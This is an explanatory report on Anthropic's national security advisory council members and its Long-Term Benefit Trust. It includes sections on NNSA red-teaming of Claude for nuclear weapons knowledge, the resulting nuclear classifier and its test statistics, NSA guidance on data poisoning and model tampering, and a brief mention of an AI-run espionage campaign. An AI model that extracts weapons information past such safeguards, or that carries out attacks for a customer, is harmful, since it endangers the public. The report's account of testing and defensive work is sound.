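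Hruby is an engineer who spent more than 30 years at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads. She directed the laboratory from 2015 to 2017 and was the first woman to lead any of the three weapons laboratories. She then worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, before leading the NNSA from July 2021 until January 2025. Her specialties include arms control, the science of nuclear weapons and preventing their spread.

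Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby ran much the same program, although they served presidents of different parties. In 2018, under Gordon-Hagerty, the NNSA adopted a plan to make new plutonium cores for warheads at two sites. Hruby kept the plan, though she told Congress that the agency would miss its 2030 production target. Under Gordon-Hagerty, the agency also ordered El Capitan, a supercomputer costing about $600 million that can run both weapons simulations and AI. It became the fastest publicly ranked computer in the world in November 2024, when Hruby was in charge.

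Gordon-Hagerty has also endorsed advice on AI as one of 12 members of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan body Congress created to review the country's nuclear strategy and forces. Its October 2023 report mainly addressed the need to deter Russia and China at the same time. One of its many recommendations was that the United States stay at the forefront of AI, quantum computing and the analysis of very large data sets. The commission thought this would help the country avoid being surprised by a rival and might also strengthen its position.

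This was a recommendation to compete. Like Mike Kuiken's case for a national AGI program, it started from the danger of discovering a rival's progress too late, but it was far more modest. It was also a small part of a long report that all 12 commission members approved, so it is weak evidence of how important Gordon-Hagerty herself considers AI.

Hruby's clearest connection with AI is the work that her agency began with Anthropic.

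### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

An AI company has difficulty checking whether its model can provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant information is classified, so most of the company's staff can't lawfully see it and may not recognize a dangerous answer. Government specialists can, so Anthropic began a partnership with the NNSA in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, which meant acting as an adversary would and trying to get harmful material out of it.

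The partnership became public that November. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for countering nuclear terrorism and proliferation, called such testing "a national security imperative". The month before, President Biden had ordered the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, but by then the NNSA had already been testing Claude for half a year.

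Anthropic does not publish the results of these tests. Secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what Claude got right could help someone build a weapon. But it means outsiders do not know whether the testers found a serious danger or only a possible one.

Hruby led the NNSA during roughly the first nine months of testing and was formally responsible for it. No known source connects her personally with the project. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* thanks the teams at the agency and the national laboratories without naming any official. She joined the council seven months after leaving the government, and her knowledge of the agency would be useful to a company that works with it. Federal law barred her from lobbying the NNSA on anyone's behalf for a year after she left, but it did not stop her from advising Anthropic.

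### The nuclear classifier

The next stage came mostly after Hruby's departure, under the second Trump administration. On 21 August 2025, six days before it announced the council, Anthropic said it had built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories. A classifier is a program that sorts material into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one separates conversations that may be about developing a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy.

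The two sides could not share everything they knew, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA used its year of testing to write a list of warning signs that was safe to share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tried it on invented prompts, some harmful and some benign. NNSA staff then checked whether the prompts had been labeled correctly, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 invented prompts.

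The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. That leaves only about 80 benign prompts out of around 300.

Eighty benign conversations is a small sample for concluding that the classifier won't flag innocent users. Even if it wrongly flagged nearly 4% of benign nuclear conversations, it could plausibly classify 80 of them without an error. The test also used mostly harmful prompts, while almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts but also flag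 almost 10,000 harmless conversations.

Anthropic found some false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic then added a second step, in which another system reviews many flagged conversations together and uses the wider context to recognize discussion of current events. Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately harmful prompts from some company testers who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than one they had prepared for, but they were still imitating misuse. Anthropic has not reported how many real attempts the classifier has caught or missed.

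Some outside experts doubt that the project addresses a real danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, called it "security theater" in an October 2025 interview with *Wired*. She argued that a model that never learned nuclear secrets can't reveal them, so a good test result may only mean that Claude lacked the knowledge. She also objected to giving private companies access to sensitive nuclear information. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told the magazine that current models did not worry him much in most cases, but that it was prudent to prepare because nobody knew what future models would be able to do in five years.

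Khlaaf's argument is a strong criticism of how much the tests can prove, but a weaker reason not to have the classifier, because a model could help a weapons program without secret information, for example by explaining and combining published science. Models have also improved a great deal since she made the argument. The safeguard probably does little harm as long as a false alarm leads only to a further check.

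It is harder to judge whether the classifier provides much protection, and that may not change. Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it publishes material on the subject only after experts have reviewed it, because the details could help or attract people who want to build a weapon.

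## Members from intelligence, cybersecurity, law and foreign policy: David Cohen, Dave Luber, Christopher Fonzone and Richard Fontaine

The other four council members worked in or around the intelligence community. David Cohen was second in command at the CIA, Dave Luber directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Christopher Fonzone was a senior government lawyer. Richard Fontaine runs a foreign policy think tank. He is also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes him the only council member with a share of formal power over Anthropic.

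### David Cohen

Cohen, a lawyer, was the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence from 2011 to 2015. His office managed American economic sanctions and had its own intelligence analysts. Much of its work in those years targeted Iran's nuclear program.

Ordinary sanctions freeze the American property of anyone on a Treasury list and forbid Americans to deal with them. These had limited effect on Iran, which already did little business with the United States. A 2010 law let the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system for doing significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks. Most international banks needed dollars more than they needed Iranian customers, so they stopped doing business with Iran. American and European measures against Iranian oil followed, and the country's exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013. In November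 2013 Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear work. Sanctions contributed to that decision, as did the election of a new Iranian president that summer.

The supply chain risk designation similarly puts pressure on a company partly through the businesses that deal with it. But Cohen used his powers mainly against foreign governments, terrorists and their financiers, and his record does not show what he thinks of using a different law against an American supplier.

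Cohen's knowledge of sanctions is useful to Anthropic, which tries to keep its models out of China. In 2014, while he was under secretary, the Treasury clarified that its sanctions also cover any company in which people on its sanctions list together own at least half. In September 2025, shortly after announcing the council, Anthropic adopted a similar test and stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude. This does not mean Cohen suggested the rule, since any sanctions lawyer would know the Treasury's test.

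Cohen was deputy director of the CIA from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2021 to 2025. During his first term, the agency created a Directorate of Digital Innovation to bring together its work on data, computing and cyber operations. In a speech at Cornell University in September 2015, he said that social media posts by the Islamic State could provide real intelligence, especially when analysts studied many of them together. Language models are well suited to that work. In 2023, during his second term, the CIA said it was building a tool like ChatGPT to help analysts search public information and trace it to the original source. Cohen helped lead the agency as it was adopting the kind of technology Anthropic sells.

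In August 2025 Cohen was a lecturer at Yale Law School, according to the biographies that Intelligence Community News reprinted.

### Dave Luber

During his long civil service career, Luber was executive director of US Cyber Command, the military organization that defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out cyberattacks. He became the NSA's director of cybersecurity in April 2024 and retired in spring 2025. Besides intercepting foreign communications, the NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and warns companies about foreign hackers. It is part of the Department of Defense, so Luber spent much of his career in the department that later excluded Anthropic.

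The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, about six months before Luber became the agency's cybersecurity director. The center studies threats to AI systems, writes security advice, and works with companies, universities and allied governments. It published its first guidance two weeks after Luber became director. He said then that AI offered great opportunities but could also create openings for malicious activity.

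That guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, was a joint publication with other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was for organizations that run an AI system someone else has built. Much of the advice was ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can log in, encrypting data and installing updates. Other parts dealt with risks particular to AI:

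- Before using a model, an organization should check that nobody has tampered with it, for example by comparing its digital fingerprint with the developer's.
- The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need extra protection because a thief who copies them has the model itself.
- Staff should test the system against inputs designed to make it misbehave, and keep records of what goes in and comes out.

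In May 2025, near the end of Luber's time in the job, the center and its partners published a second guide, on the data used to train and run AI. One risk it covers is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful material in a training set. For example, an attacker could buy an expired web address that a public data set still links to and put new content there. The guide advises organizations to record where their data came from and use digital signatures to detect changes.

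Both guides are voluntary and mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers. Attackers can also use an AI system as a tool, as in the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025. Checking a model's fingerprint and guarding its weights would not stop a customer who opens an account and gives the model harmful instructions. Luber's experience is relevant to that problem too, because he also worked on foreign cyber operations and security partnerships with companies. The announcement lists his former posts but no employer as of August 2025.

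### Christopher Fonzone

Fonzone's legal work in government is closely related to the main issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Under President Obama, he was a special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel and then the top lawyer for the National Security Council. He was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin between the Obama and Biden administrations. Under President Biden, he was general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence community, and later headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The announcement does not list a current employer for him or Luber.

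Fonzone's clearest public position is on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures every year, but the government doesn't need a warrant for each foreign target. Some of those foreigners communicate with Americans, so the government also collects Americans' messages, and agencies can later search the collection for a particular American.

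In June 2023 Fonzone and Cohen testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, along with officials from the NSA, the FBI and the Justice Department. They asked Congress to renew Section 702, which was due to expire that year. The Biden administration opposed a general requirement that agencies get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. It argued that these searches often have to be quick and that officials seldom have enough evidence for a warrant at that stage. Critics replied that the government should not be able to read an American's messages without a warrant merely because it had already collected them.

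Both sides could cite the FBI's record. The FBI had broken the rules many times, including in searches for information about protesters and political donors. But after it changed its systems and training, its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 204,000 in 2022. In April 2024 Congress renewed the law for two years, after the House rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212.

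Fonzone defended a large surveillance program that he considered lawful and necessary. The program is not allowed to target Americans, and he argued for it partly by citing its safeguards, so his defense of it does not make him a supporter of mass surveillance of Americans. It also does not show what he thinks of the limits in Anthropic's contract.

Fonzone's career helps explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon could both claim to respect the law and still disagree. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have added little to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term if all such surveillance were illegal. But the government can lawfully buy some data about Americans, including records of their movements, that it might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In June 2023, when Fonzone was its general counsel, the intelligence director's office released an advisers' report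 that acknowledged such data was valuable to the agencies but also threatened privacy. AI makes these records much easier to combine and search, so a lawful purchase could lead to what many people would call mass surveillance.

The executive branch also interprets the law before any court does. The Office of Legal Counsel, which Fonzone led, gives legal advice to the president and the agencies, and by long custom the executive branch treats its opinions as binding. Courts can reject an opinion, but they may never review a secret program. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the office approved a warrantless surveillance program, and in 2004, under a different head, it concluded that part of the program had no adequate legal basis. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" accepts this uncertainty about what the law allows. If it writes its own limits instead, it asks the government to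 accept a private company's judgment.

### Richard Fontaine

Fontaine worked for the State Department, the National Security Council and Congress, where he advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, the Pentagon advisory body on which Lisa Gordon-Hagerty served briefly. He is now chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies defense and foreign policy. He joined Anthropic's trust in June 2025, almost three months before the company announced the council.

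Fontaine's writing treats technology as part of a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. In a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* essay with Kara Frederick, then a CNAS colleague, he warned that new technology would make older methods of propaganda and repression look primitive. The following year, in *Foreign Affairs*, he and Jared Cohen, then a Google executive and no relation to the council's David Cohen, proposed a "T-12" group of technologically advanced democracies, including the United States, Japan, Germany, India and Israel. Members would share information and coordinate policy on supply chains, technical standards and the misuse of technology by authoritarian states. *Lost Decade* (2024), which Fontaine wrote with Robert Blackwill, argues that the United States responded too slowly to China's rise and should move military forces from Europe and the Middle East to Asia.

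These works fit well with Anthropic's aim of keeping democracies ahead in AI. They also treat surveillance as a serious danger, but mainly when authoritarian governments use it, so they do not settle whether a company should limit how the American military uses its products.

When Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee, Fontaine said that transformative AI was on the "near-term horizon" and that companies had to consider its effects on "our security, our jobs, and our human interactions". That is a broader view than that of some people in national security, who regard AI mainly as another weapon or source of economic strength. He also called the trust a valuable way to help Anthropic's leaders make critical decisions. He made these comments for a company press release, where a new trustee would be unlikely to express doubts.

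### What the trust controls

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive and oversee the business. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to a body with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a class of stock, called Class T, which only the trust can hold. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that this stock has no economic value. Its voting rights now let the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

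The trust has five seats, one of which is vacant. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, but the trustees now choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the trust, compares this to how hospital directors are appointed. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original group. The other current trustees are Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

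The trustees do not manage Anthropic. The company said it expected them to concentrate on long-term and extreme risks rather than intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that its leaders had reason to test new models carefully instead of always trying to release them first. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else as one of them.

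As a trustee, Fontaine could not have directly ordered or forbidden Anthropic to sign a contract with the Pentagon. He and the other trustees could have tried to replace directors whose decisions they thought contrary to the company's mission. The council is not known to have any power to replace directors.

The trust's power also has limits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold special shares carrying 50.1% of the shareholder vote. A majority of the founders can therefore elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The trust also has less control over one of its own four seats. If it appoints someone to that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

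The founders have three seats and the trust fully controls three, so in an open conflict between them, the employees may decide who holds the seventh. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026) means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

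The trust could choose a majority of the board, but by late October 2026 it had not fully used that power. One of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its choices made up only three of the six sitting directors. Under the company's rules in early October, as loops describes them, the chief executive could break a tie.

It is also unclear how involved the trust or the board would be in an urgent decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to leave such a decision to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

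### The criticism of Fontaine's roles

Jacobin's article of 19 November 2026 is about that gamble. It argues that the choice of trustees shows what Anthropic thinks humanity's interests are, and that Fontaine's place among them reflects a growing union of the company, effective altruism and the national security establishment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has strongly influenced AI safety. The article confirms that Fontaine was still a trustee and the head of CNAS, and adds that he is North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private group of officials, executives and academics from North America, Europe and East Asia.

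Some of the criticism of Fontaine is guilt by association. Jacobin cites a report on democracy that the commission published in 1975, which is poor evidence of what he believes half a century later. The more serious concern is that the trust's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, while Fontaine has spent his career on the security of one country and its allies. Those interests can conflict, for example if a faster race with China makes the United States safer for a time but increases the risk of an accident that would harm everyone.

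A trust that oversees a major AI company needs someone who understands national security, and Fontaine is only one of four trustees. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms while he was a trustee. His vote or advice on that decision is not public, but the refusal would be unlikely if his seat had given the security establishment control of the company.

Anthropic answers doubts about its trustees' independence mainly by limiting their financial interest in the company. In July 2026 it said that trustees own no shares, take no part of its profits and receive pay only for their time and service. These rules remove the most obvious reason for a trustee to put profit first. They also suggest that Fontaine, who is a trustee, receives no shares for his work on the council.

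But trustees can lose their independence in ways that the ban on owning shares does not address. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been entirely independent as a trustee, but his move shows that trustees can later work for the company they are supposed to check. Fontaine's place on the council raises a related problem, because he helps the company find government uses for its products while he is also supposed to judge its conduct from outside as a trustee. He might one day have to judge a project that he had encouraged.

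His job at CNAS creates a different conflict, because the think tank publishes research and holds events on policies that affect Anthropic. CNAS lists its donors on its website every year, says it does not lobby, and takes no institutional positions. But readers would not learn from the donor list alone that CNAS's chief executive has a role at a company the research may discuss.

At a CNAS event on 10 March 2026, for example, the think tank's executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called the government's treatment of Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute "totally inappropriate" and an act of retribution, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). He said the designation was meant to keep foreign technology that might allow spying or sabotage out of military systems, and that the government had used it against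 the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He also noted that the military had used Anthropic's tools to plan operations against Iran within a day of the designation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI center and is now an adjunct fellow at CNAS, called excluding Anthropic shortsighted.

Scharre's arguments can be judged on their merits, and many people with no connection to Anthropic made similar ones. CNAS staff speak for themselves, so his arguments are not evidence of Fontaine's opinion. But Scharre works for Fontaine, who helps choose most of Anthropic's directors, and an audience would reasonably want to know that. Neither Broadband Breakfast's report nor CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026), a short notice of a radio interview with Scharre on the same subject, mentions the connection, although the speakers may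 have disclosed it at the time.
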